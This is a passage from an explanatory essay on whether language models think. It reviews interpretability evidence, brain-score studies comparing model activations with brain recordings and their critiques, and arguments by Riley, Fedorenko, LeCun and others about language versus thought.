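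Most of their eight language tasks also tested grammar, such as whether a model continues "the keys" with "are". Only one mainly tested word meanings. The result is therefore good evidence that grammar is separate from reasoning, but weaker evidence that word meanings are.

### Whether the silent steps are in language

There are two ways to interpret these findings. One is that language models, like brains, have machinery for language that is largely separate from their machinery for reasoning. For example, Claude could write fluent Spanish while answering questions as if the passage were French, and Han and colleagues could disrupt a model's grammar with little effect on its reasoning. The other is that the models reason silently in words, since the patterns that carry their intermediate results also make particular words more likely.

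The second interpretation depends heavily on what the lens can find. The lens has one direction for each token, so it can only describe a thought as a list of tokens. In their contribution to the commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues point out that the model might have a single concept of a dog, while its vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien". It might also have a concept of a sheepdog, which has no single token. The comparison between the parts of a pattern inside and outside the J-space is some evidence that word-linked patterns are special, but it used concepts that have convenient names, so it could not have revealed reasoning with concepts that lack them.

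A thought can also be linked to a word without being verbal. A person who pictures a spider is more likely to say "spider", but the picture is not a word. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the lens showed the English word "big" while the model worked out the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Replacing "big" with "long" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". The model may have been thinking in English, but Nanda notes that English and Chinese words with the same meaning probably have similar directions, and the English one may rank higher just because English is more common in the training data. In Qwen, whose vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, his team found Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" while the model read ambiguous English lines.

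A language also needs rules for combining words, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens does not show how concepts combine. A readout of "Mary", "John" and "loves" would not reveal who loves whom. The model must keep track of such structure somehow, or it could not calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The researchers also found that the features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and other low-level bookkeeping.

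So if the silent medium is a language, it has a vocabulary but no grammar that anyone has observed. It may be closer to Fodor's language of thought, with symbols that happen to be easy to translate into words. Dehaene and Naccache see a hint of this in the J-space, where a few patterns are usually very active and the rest are nearly inactive, as one would expect if a network were imitating separate symbols. But Fodor's theory also requires rules for combining the symbols, and nobody has yet found such rules in the J-space.

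The two interpretations are compatible if "language" means grammar in the first and word meanings in the second. Varley and Siegal made a similar distinction for people when they proposed that language helps thought mainly through its vocabulary. A model's silent steps, though, may be linked to words only because words are all it can produce. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing this by looking inside models that also generate images. If the form of the output shapes the silent steps, some of those steps should be visual.

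## How model activity is compared with brain activity

To find out whether a language model and a brain compute anything similar, researchers give people and the model the same text and test whether the model's activations predict the people's brain activity. They often do, at least partly. Some researchers conclude that models and brains process language in much the same way, while others think the match has less interesting explanations.

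### Four kinds of similarity

Two systems can be alike in what they do, in how they represent information, in the steps they carry out, or in why they came to work that way. For example, two pupils adding 36 and 59 share behaviour if both answer 95, and their behaviour is more alike if they also hesitate over the same sums and make the same mistakes. They share a representation if both treat 36 as three tens and six units. They share an algorithm if both add the units first and then carry the one. They share a cause if both add this way for the same reason, such as having had the same teacher.

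A model can give the same answer as a person without working it out the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59, for example, but doesn't carry the one. Similarly, models that write more tokens on problems that take people longer may still solve those problems differently. Arthur, who found such a match for abductive reasoning, describes it as an empirical pattern and not a claim about mechanism. Comparisons with brain recordings aim to show more than similar behaviour, usually that models and brains share representations.

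### How to calculate a brain score

The standard tool is an encoding model, a statistical model that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Researchers build and test one as follows:

1. People read or hear some text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The researchers give the language model the same text and save its activations from one layer.
2. For each voxel or electrode, the researchers fit a formula that predicts the response to a sentence from the model's activations for that sentence.
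3. They use the formula to predict the responses to other sentences, which they left out of step 2.
4. They calculate the correlation, r, between the predicted and actual responses.
5. They divide r by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach with recordings this noisy.

The formula multiplies each activation x by a weight w and adds up the results:

predicted response = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

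GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 activations per layer, while a typical experiment has a few hundred sentences. With more weights than sentences, the formula could fit the first set of sentences perfectly, noise included, and then fail on new ones. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights, a method called ridge regression. They choose the weights that make this total as small as possible:

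Σ(actual response − predicted response)² + λ × Σw²

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. The final step gives the "brain score":

brain score = r ÷ noise ceiling

To estimate the ceiling, researchers often test how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.32 and the ceiling is 0.40, the brain score is 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.80. Although the score is 0.80, the model explains only about 10% of the variation in the raw recordings, because the share explained is the square of the correlation (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Even a perfect model would explain only 16% (0.40²), so this model explains roughly two thirds of what a perfect model could.

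### Scores close to the ceiling

The most impressive early results came from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. They tested 43 models on three sets of recordings from the language network, and GPT2-XL did best overall. The last column of the table shows its approximate raw correlation, which is its score multiplied by the ceiling.

| Recordings | Ceiling | Brain score of GPT2-XL | Raw correlation |
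|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of people reading short passages | 0.32 | Close to 1.00 | About 0.32 |
| Electrodes in people reading single sentences | 0.17 | Close to 1.00 | About 0.17 |
| Scans of people listening to stories | 0.20 | 0.32 | About 0.06 |

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44) and to match people's reading times more closely (0.67). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not predict brain scores. They concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is "optimized for predictive processing". A good fit is not enough to support this claim about a shared cause, because a model that predicts text well probably has richer information about words in general, which could help it predict brain activity even if the brain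 is not predicting anything.

Even before training, when its weights were still random, GPT2-XL scored about 51% on average. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the network's design might already be somewhat brain-like.

### Neighbouring moments and sentence position

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Idan Blank worked on both studies. Their main objection was that the earlier study had shuffled the sentences before choosing which to hold out, so some sentences from a passage were used to fit the formula while others from the same passage were used to test it.

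Brain recordings change slowly, so two neighbouring moments look similar whatever the person is reading. Someone who knows the temperature at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. can similarly guess it at 3 p.m. without understanding the weather. A formula that predicts brain activity from model activity can therefore do well on a held-out sentence just by identifying which passage it came from, if the formula was fitted to other sentences from that passage.

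Feghhi and colleagues used a predictor that contained no information about the text to demonstrate the problem. The predictor gave similar numbers to neighbouring moments in a passage and unrelated numbers to different passages. With shuffled sentences, it outperformed GPT2-XL on the passages. On the stories, it explained about 100 times as much variation as GPT2-XL. When the researchers kept each passage or story whole, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variation for the passages. For the stories, it did no better than a formula that always predicted the average response.

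They then tested how much of the remaining fit came from simpler properties of the text. Suppose simple predictors explain 4% of the variation, GPT2-XL alone also explains 4%, and the two together explain 5%. GPT2-XL adds only one percentage point, so the simple predictors account for the other three of its four, or 75% of its success. In general:

share accounted for = 1 − (both together − simple predictors alone) ÷ language model alone

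The table shows this share for the two experiments with passages as the researchers added each kind of predictor in turn. A static word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning and stays the same in every context.

| Predictors | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
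| The same, plus which sense of each word applies | 86% | 93% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For the untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100% of the fit, which removes most of the reason to think an untrained transformer is already brain-like. For the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of the trained model's fit.

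The trained model's match with brain activity depends on word meanings, which are a central part of language, so it is still a match between representations. But these recordings provide little evidence that GPT2-XL and the brain combine words in the same way. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex predictors might have a larger advantage in experiments that record much more data from each person.

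In a later paper, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and two colleagues tested a wider range of models and methods. They again found that position and word rate together rivalled trained models in predicting brain activity and fully accounted for the fit of untrained ones. They note that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes.

### What remains after stricter tests

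The correlation between models and brains does not come only from shuffled sentences. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlation remains when researchers use far fewer numbers to represent each text, and that it appears only with models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports the correlation in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French.

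The cross-lingual study also tested why some layers fit brain activity better than others. A measure of how unexpected each word is did not reproduce the differences between layers, as it should have if prediction explained the fit. The study suggests that models and brains mostly share stable information about what words mean. This agrees with Feghhi and colleagues' findings and counts against prediction as the shared cause.

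*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a much more negative result from 414 comparisons between models and brain recordings. The model did better than a baseline of simple features in 196 of them, but it never also beat the strictest controls, which included random numbers and the model's own activations shifted to the wrong moments. Jia checked that the method could detect a real match, and in one data set, recordings from one session did match those from another. However, only 35 of the 414 comparisons gave a positive raw correlation. The models barely predicted these recordings, so the failure may have as much to do with the data, or how Jia processed them, as with the models.

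Jia's method also requires a model to reproduce how responses in different parts of the brain relate to one another. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a vision study, shows why this is useful. It found that the relations between visual areas were very similar from person to person, but models that predicted one area well often failed to reproduce its relations to the others. A model can therefore predict brain activity well without being a good theory of what the brain is doing.

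The best evidence for a shared algorithm concerns the order of processing. According to Neuroscience News, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in people's brains while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The sequence of brain responses to each word paralleled the order of the layers in GPT-2 and Llama 2, from simple features of the word to its meaning in context. Ordinary brain scans are too slow to show this sequence. But many different systems might process simple features before complex ones, so a shared order does not imply that the brain and the models take the same steps. A language model's layers also lack the brain's loops.

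Most of these studies only observe a correlation, but *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment. Researchers trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and compared them with similar models that kept their fit to the brain. Across more than 200 tasks, the models with the worse fit did worse on syntax, word meaning, discourse and reasoning. So the information that predicts brain activity seems to be useful to a model, or at least hard to remove without damaging something useful. The experiment doesn't show that the brain uses this information in the same way.

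### How brain fit changes during training

If models resemble the language network because both process language, the resemblance should grow while a model is learning language and then level off. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested this with eight models from the Pythia family. Pythia's developers had saved copies of each model throughout its training on about 300 billion tokens, and the researchers compared 34 of these copies with five sets of brain recordings. They tested each formula on stories or topics that had not been used to fit it, which halved the trained models' raw scores on one data set.

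Two grammar tests measured formal competence. In one, the model is given two nearly identical sentences and should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Six other tests measured functional competence, including general knowledge and reasoning about physical and social situations.

Brain fit hardly changed over the first 128 million training tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion and levelled off. Formal competence followed a similar course, levelling off at around 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. Across training, brain fit followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence. Another model, SmolLM2, showed the same plateau, with an average brain score that stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens.

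The scores behind these averages vary widely. At the end of training, SmolLM2 scored 1.05 on the short passages and 0.05 on one set of stories. A score above 1 should be impossible, and it shows how uncertain the ceilings are. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.32 for the passages, while AlKhamissi and colleagues estimated 0.09 and 0.14 for the two experiments in that data set. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.10 by these ceilings would give scores of about 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7. The plateau is more reliable than the scores because the researchers divided by the same ceilings at every stage of training.

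Two other findings weaken the conclusions of the 2021 study. Over roughly the first 2 billion tokens of training, the models got better at predicting both text and brain activity. After that, their text predictions kept improving but their predictions of brain activity did not. Larger models also had no advantage when the researchers used 128 units from every model. Earlier comparisons had used more activations from larger models to predict brain activity.

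*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the link with formal competence in another way. In most people, language depends more on the left side of the brain than on the right. During training, the activations of the model OLMo-2 came to predict activity on one side better than on the other. The timing of this change matched the model's progress on grammar but not on arithmetic. In French and Chinese, which made up little of the training data, both the model's grammar and the asymmetry developed later than in English.

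The timing doesn't show that grammar produces the fit, because a model may well learn the meanings of common words during the same period. Feghhi and colleagues found that word meanings explained much more of the fit than sentence structure did. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used only the units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords, so their comparison would miss what a model later learns about the world if it stores that knowledge in other units. Their results are good evidence that a model can gain many abilities without becoming a better match for the language network, but weaker evidence about what the match consists of.

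### Sentences that differ in who did what

A model could score well on ordinary text just by representing which words it contains. In "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", a list of the words is enough to tell most of the story. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, a study in the journal eLife that they revised in May 2026, therefore used sentences in which word order matters. (This is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.)

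The study used six sets of 18 sentences. Within each set, some sentences added details or replaced a word, while others swapped the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment." Thirty people read all 108 sentences in a high-resolution scanner, usually four times each, and answered occasional questions to check that they were paying attention.

Fodor and colleagues compared patterns of similarity instead of fitting an encoding model. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the brain's two responses were and how similar the model's two representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The 108 sentences gave 5,778 pairs (108 × 107 ÷ 2), of which 918 paired sentences from the same set, which shared many words.

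Across all the pairs, transformers matched the language network no better than a method that averaged word vectors and ignored word order. The table shows the results for the 918 harder pairs, and how well each method matched the judgements of 502 other people, who rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

| Method | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
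|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers (mean) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of how the parts of the sentence relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as who acted | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the similarity | Not tested | 0.838 |

The transformers did better than averaging word vectors but worse than methods that explicitly represented roles. They treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a representation like the brain's.

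Transformers may still be able to tell who did what. GPT-4's ratings matched people's better than any other method did, and the researchers used GPT-4 to identify the roles for the method that best matched the brain. Suppose a model represents a sentence with 100 numbers, of which 95 depend on the words and five on their roles. Two sentences with exchanged roles would share 95 numbers and look almost identical overall, but the model could still use the other five to work out who brought whom. An encoding model could give those five numbers large weights, but this kind of comparison gives them no special importance. A model and a brain can therefore behave similarly, and even contain some of the same information, but organise that information differently.

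The ranking also makes the brain results look clearer than they are. The highest correlation, 0.070, corresponds to about half a percent of the variation. More puzzlingly, people's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain responses. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the raters compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. But if human judgements of meaning don't match these brain responses, a model's failure to match the responses doesn't necessarily mean it misunderstood the sentences. The eLife editors judged the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

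### Fedorenko's comparison with early language models

Quanta Magazine asked Fedorenko whether there is essentially a language model inside everyone's brain, and she answered, "Pretty much." She called the brain's language network "very similar in many ways to early LLMs", because those models picked up the patterns of a language and the links between its words.

The comparison covers only the language network, a small part of the brain. Its tissue would be about the size of a strawberry if gathered in one place. Fedorenko describes the network as a set of pointers to meanings stored elsewhere in the brain, and says that thinking happens outside it. It responds as strongly to Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence that makes sense. People can also produce fluent language with little coherent content, as early models often did.

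The comparison applies to early models such as GPT-2, which could write grammatical text but could do very little reasoning. Current models prove theorems, and the neurons that matter most for their reasoning are partly separate from those that matter most for grammar. A resemblance between the language network and GPT-2 would therefore not show that a current model is only a language network, or that a whole person resembles GPT-2. Most of the evidence on how well models match brain activity also comes from GPT-2 and other small models, so we can conclude little from it about the most capable ones.

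Fedorenko mainly compares behaviour and representation. The evidence for a similarity is strongest for word meanings, and the eLife study gives some reason to doubt that it extends to whole sentences. There is little evidence that brains and models share an algorithm, and they differ in some clear ways. Fedorenko says the language network handles chunks of at most eight to ten words, whereas even GPT-2 can use hundreds of words at once. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, she and her colleagues say the correspondence is not one-to-one, because models also learn patterns outside ordinary human language, such as where a line of text breaks.

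A similar comparison for reasoning would need recordings from the multiple demand network, but AlKhamissi and colleagues explain that suitable data are lacking. The texts in public data sets do not reliably engage this network. Most studies of it record one average response to hard problems and another to easy ones, while an encoding model needs a separate response to each problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect suitable recordings to show that a model's fit to the multiple demand network improves as the model learns to reason, even after its fit to the language network has stopped improving.

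## The public argument that language models cannot think

One argument that language models cannot think is that the brain's language network resembles an early language model, and people do their thinking outside that network. Critics made a similar claim for other reasons before ChatGPT existed. In August 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in the magazine Noema that a system trained on words alone would never come close to human understanding, because language conveys only a small part of what people know.

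Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a different argument in The New York Times in March 2023. They described ChatGPT as an engine for finding statistical patterns in enormous amounts of data, and said that the human mind works from little data and looks for explanations. A machine might predict that an apple will fall when dropped, but in their view thinking also requires explaining why it falls. Their argument doesn't depend on separating thought from language, which is the main premise of the argument that later became popular. Chomsky would reject that premise, because he regards language as an instrument of thought.

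### Riley's essay and the court that cited it

The neuroscience version of this argument reached a wide audience on 25 November 2025, when The Verge published Benjamin Riley's essay *Large language mistake* (2025). Riley runs Cognitive Resonance, a consultancy that helps people understand how generative AI works. He was answering the heads of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, who had said that superintelligence was in sight or that AI might soon be smarter than a Nobel laureate. Riley thinks they have confused language with intelligence. Most of his evidence comes from Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson's review of research on brain scans and aphasia. He adds that anyone who watches a baby can see that it thinks before it can talk.

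Riley writes cautiously at one point that we have "little reason to believe" that better models of language will match human intelligence, but elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that language models emulate communication and not thinking, "no matter how many data centers we build". The stronger claim spread further. Slashdot users discussed the essay under the headline "AI Can't Think", and Landymore's Futurism article *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* presented it as showing that the technology is fundamentally incapable of intelligence. LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, according to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a critical reply on Substack.

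A week after the essay appeared, a US federal judge cited it in Jarrus v. Governor of Michigan, a case in which Michael Jarrus and his mother represented themselves. They had filed a document written with ChatGPT that misdescribed the rulings in three real cases. On 2 December 2025 Judge F. Kay Behm fined them $300 each, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025). Evans Legal's *Problems with “Chatbots* reproduces the passage in which Behm quotes Riley by name to explain why a language model "does not reason in the way a litigant must". The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* (2025) congratulated Riley.

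The fine did not depend on Riley's theory, because the plaintiffs had ignored a warning and misrepresented three cases, which would have broken the same rule even if a person had written every word. The citation is evidence of the essay's reach, but it does not add to the evidence about what models do.

### The logic study as a verdict on AI

In July 2026 the study of logical reasoning by Kean and colleagues gave the argument new material. One example from the press is *MIT脑科学研究证实逻辑推理不依赖语言，思维与语言可分离* (2026), an essay that the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished from WeChat. The headline was that thinking needs no language and that AI should change its brain. The writer reports that, according to MIT's brain scientists, a system that starts from language can never arrive at reasoning, and compares training a model on text to learning the piano by reading scores.

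Kean's own comments on AI are quite different, and they do not imply that training on text cannot work. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, quotes Kean as saying that the human arrangement need not be "the only architecture capable of supporting complex thought". Kean said that artificial systems might achieve similar abilities with very different representations and computations, and that language models convincingly emulate many forms of human reasoning. In Kean's view, the difference between brains and models might help explain where models succeed and where they characteristically fail, and might be useful to people who design them.

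Fedorenko's statements don't support the verdict either. She has said that until recently she thought reasoning in neural networks was a long way off, which implies that she now thinks it has arrived. In 2023 she, Mahowald and colleagues suspected that a humanlike model would need separate mechanisms for language and thought, but that concerned how the finished system would have to be organised, not what it could learn from.

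The 虎嗅网 essay contains evidence against its own conclusion. The writer describes a study by Han and colleagues, including Fedorenko, in which disabling a model's language neurons left its physical reasoning almost intact. The writer takes this as a sign that intelligence has a common organisation in brains and machines. But these models learned largely from text, so if they have partly separate machinery for reasoning, they acquired it through the kind of training the essay says is a dead end.

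### Testing the steps

Riley does not number the steps of his argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Human thought does not need language.
2. Language models model only language.
3. So more language modelling will not produce thought.

The first premise is largely right about how adults think, though Riley overstates the evidence. He writes that studies of brain damage show "conclusively" that losing language does not fundamentally impair the ability to think. Some people with severe aphasia reason as well as anyone, but many others lose some reasoning ability along with their language. More importantly, the premise is about whether adults who have already learned a language need it to think, not how much they learned from it. Riley accepts that they learned a lot. He quotes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who says that language lets people learn from others with "extraordinary efficiency,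 fidelity, and precision", which amounts to saying that language is good training data.

The second premise could mean that models learn only from language. This was roughly true of early models, but the leading ones also learn from images, computer code and rewards for correct answers. The premise could also mean that models learn only about words. There is good evidence against this. The network trained on lists of Othello moves learned to represent the board, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas as a step towards naming the state capital.

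In an interview with Baránek (2026), *We Need the Friction of Existence*, Riley defended something like the second reading with a comparison he credits to the neuroscientist Paul Cisek. He likens people who see general intelligence in language models to stage magicians who go backstage after a successful trick and wonder whether it was real magic. Riley says we know how the trick works, because "it's a statistical process". Engineers do know how training adjusts the weights, but that doesn't tell them in advance what the resulting network will compute, and neither does calling the process statistical. This is why researchers had to experiment on Claude to find the unwritten step about Texas.

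Riley also argues that someone who loses language can still reason, fall in love and move about the world, whereas a language model without language would be nothing at all. *The Larger Language Mistake* answers that a brain without neural activity would be nothing either. A better reply is that Riley's comparison confuses learning from language with using it. A model that had never received any text would still have random weights, but the patients in the aphasia studies had decades of language before their injuries. The fair comparison is with a trained model whose language machinery has been damaged. Han and colleagues came close to that experiment when they disrupted the grammar of trained models, which could still reason afterward.

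Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The first premise concerns the medium in which people think, while the conclusion concerns what a machine can learn from a certain kind of data. Reasoning of the same form gives a false result for Othello:

1. People can play Othello without knowing any notation for the moves.
2. The network learned only from notation.
3. So the network will not learn anything about the board.

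Both premises are true, but the network did learn about the board, because the moves in the lists depended on it. Similarly, people's reasoning affects what they write, so text may contain information about reasoning even if none of the reasoning took place in words. *The Larger Language Mistake* supports this with Fedorenko and colleagues' own statement that language reflects the sophistication of human thinking. A reflection has to correspond in some way to what it reflects. Two functions can therefore occupy separate parts of the brain while the output of one carries information about the other. Text may not contain enough of this information, and training may not extract it, but brain scans cannot settle either question.

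### Premises that would complete the argument

The argument would be valid if one added the premise that a system cannot learn from language anything that people can do or know without language. The piano comparison in 虎嗅网 relies on something like this premise. But as a general rule the premise is false even for people, since people born blind learn the colours of objects from what others say.

A more defensible premise is that text lacks something that thought requires, and several people have argued for versions of this. Bender and Koller hold that text alone does not contain the relation between words and what speakers mean by them. Browning and LeCun hold that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a model trained on text could only ever have evidence about text. Any of them could be right, but their arguments don't rely on aphasia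 or brain scans. If text lacks what thought requires, training on text alone will not produce thought even if people do think in English, so Riley's first premise would be unnecessary.

The neuroscience would matter if the missing premise were that thinking requires machinery separate from the machinery for language, as in the brain, and that training on text cannot produce such separate machinery. Mahowald and colleagues suspected that the first part is true, at least for humanlike models, but Kean's remark about other architectures is a reason to doubt it. Han and colleagues' results count against the second part, although they found only a partial separation.

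Lupyan and colleagues raise the reverse argument, that the success of language models is evidence that language is important for people. This argument has a gap much like the one in Riley's, because a machine might depend on language for something that children inherit or get from their senses. Neither argument works without evidence about how people and machines learn.

### Riley's replies to critics

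Riley answered his critics in a Substack post, which *The Larger Language Mistake* quotes at length. His best reply concerns what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but cannot easily explain, such as riding a bicycle, playing an instrument or solving a jigsaw puzzle. People learn these mostly by doing them, so writing provides an "expansive yet ultimately limited database of knowledge".

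*The Larger Language Mistake* responds that a reader can infer what cycling involves from a detailed enough description. That does not teach anyone to balance, so Riley's point holds for physical skills. Polanyi, a former chemist, thought that researchers learn much of scientific practice from one another by example. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI that is supposed to run experiments. It is a smaller obstacle in mathematics, where a finished proof has to be explicit and much of the craft has been published.

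Riley's second reply is that intelligence is a fuzzy concept, so the human brain is the best standard we have. He adds that engineers originally modelled artificial neural networks on the brain, so it would be strange to set the brain aside when judging them. This is reasonable if the standard is what people can do. If nobody can define intelligence, it makes sense to ask whether a machine can plan a journey or notice a bad argument as well as a person can. But a machine could meet that standard without working the way a brain does. Riley grants that chess programs surpassed people by different means. He says "Maybe!" to the idea that AI might also reach general intelligence by an unusual route, but then says there is no obvious reason to expect it from training on text. If one does use the brain's organisation as the standard, the partly separate neurons that Han and colleagues found should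 count in the models' favour.

The third reply narrows the claim. Riley writes that his point is only that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots". Hardly anyone would dispute this, because omniscience is an extreme standard. A more useful version is that no amount of text is enough on its own. Many developers seem to agree, since they also train models on problems with checkable answers and let them run programs. The narrower claim may well be right, but it cannot support the bolder statement about language models in general, because the models that people now argue about have had this further training.

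### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds what he calls world models. Given a summary of the current situation and a possible action, a world model predicts a summary of the situation that would follow. A robot with such a model can predict the results of several actions, then carry out the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun told a conference in July 2026 that large language models are a dead end.

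LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul in October, in remarks reported by 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that understanding language has turned out to be easy for machines, and understanding the real world hard. Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a new task without training. He said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the physical world is much less predictable.

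A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can assign a probability to every possible next token. But a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No system can list them all, and most of the differences between them, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, don't matter. LeCun's networks therefore predict an abstract summary of the scene.

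The evidence for this method is good but limited. V-JEPA, developed at Meta while LeCun was there, could pick out physically impossible videos far better than networks that predicted pixels, and its successor could plan a robot arm's movements. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study from 29 October 2026 in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If this is right, size does not make up for the wrong kind of training, at least for this purpose.

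These results support LeCun's claim about the physical world. They are not evidence that language models cannot reason about anything else, and LeCun now says such models are good at mathematics and code. He has welcomed the brain findings, but his argument does not depend on them. It concerns what text leaves out, so it would be just as strong if people reasoned in sentences. The comparison with a teenager is slightly unfair, since a new driver has already spent more than fifteen years watching things move. But that is more or less LeCun's point, because a text-trained model has never had that experience.

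### Mistaking fluency for thought

The opposite mistake is to assume that a system thinks because it writes well. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what people typed and turned their statements into questions. Some users confided in it as if it understood them, although nothing in the program represented what they were talking about.

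*Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence*, an essay about chatbots, connects this mistake to underestimating people who have difficulty with language. In both cases, people judge intelligence by fluency. Kean writes that because people ordinarily reveal their thoughts by talking, others can easily mistake the loss of language in aphasia for a loss of intellect. S.A. and G.S. show how wrong that can be. The chatbot essay rejects the idea that people see minds in chatbots for the same reason that they see faces in clouds. Image generators rely on related technology, but they have not similarly persuaded people that they understand anything.

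The Michigan case shows how fluent writing can mislead. ChatGPT misdescribed three real cases, but its descriptions sounded like things a court might have decided. Behm noted that a judge who recognises a case name might assume that the description is accurate. The fluent prose was therefore poor evidence that the model had worked out what the cases meant. But errors in one filing are also poor evidence that models never reason. Lawyers overstate cases too, as Behm acknowledged, and a system that reasons badly could make the same errors as one that doesn't reason.

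### The prediction that models would only recombine

Riley ended his essay by predicting that an AI system "might remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways" but would be able to do nothing more. He based this on the history of science, not on brain scans. According to the historian Thomas Kuhn, scientists change their basic framework when new questions no longer fit the old one. The philosopher Richard Rorty added that they do so out of dissatisfaction, which leads them to create new metaphors. Riley sees no reason why a machine would ever become dissatisfied with its data, so he expects even a system with the full range of human abilities to remain a "dead-metaphor machine".

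Landymore describes a related analysis by David Cropley, who studies innovation at the University of South Australia and concluded that the creativity of language models is "capped at the level of an average human". Cropley argues that because these models choose words by probability, the more original their output is, the more likely it is to be nonsense. To illustrate, suppose we score how sensible a choice is by its probability p and how original it is by 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5.

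This limit applies to single choices, but a long piece of work consists of many. If each of 100 steps has a probability of 0.9, every step is sensible, but the probability of that exact sequence is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A model can therefore reach an unusual result through ordinary steps. It can also make many attempts and discard those that fail a check, so its best result may be far better than its typical one.

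In June 2026 Riley still described the output of language models as "an average of human thought", although he told Baránek that a model that could also write and run code might do more than any individual could with a computer. Claude helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture the following month and the Riemann hypothesis in November, and nobody could have obtained either answer by averaging what people had already written.

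If "remix and recycle" means that models can only repeat what people know, the prediction has failed. Riley could say he meant only that models would build new results from existing concepts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may fit that description, but so does most good human mathematics. *The Larger Language Mistake* makes a similar point about Riley's own example, Einstein, who drew on Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz and Poincaré, among others. If this counts as recycling, then recycling can lead to great discoveries.

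Riley's point about dissatisfaction has held up better. A model that checks its work can abandon an approach that isn't working, which serves some of the same purpose as dissatisfaction. But in the best-known cases, people chose the problems, which mathematicians had long considered important. The results don't show that a model would notice if a whole field were asking the wrong questions.

The sociologist Harry Collins defends a version of the prediction that allows for the mathematics. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he distinguishes closed problems, where people have already settled the rules or cleaned the data, from open ones, where scientists still have to agree on what counts as data. He accepts that computers can make real discoveries in closed problems, including some that people could not make. His example of the limit is BACON, a program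 from around 1980 that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work from raw observations. Collins argues that frontier science needs new language for unforeseen problems, and that only a community of practising scientists can create it.

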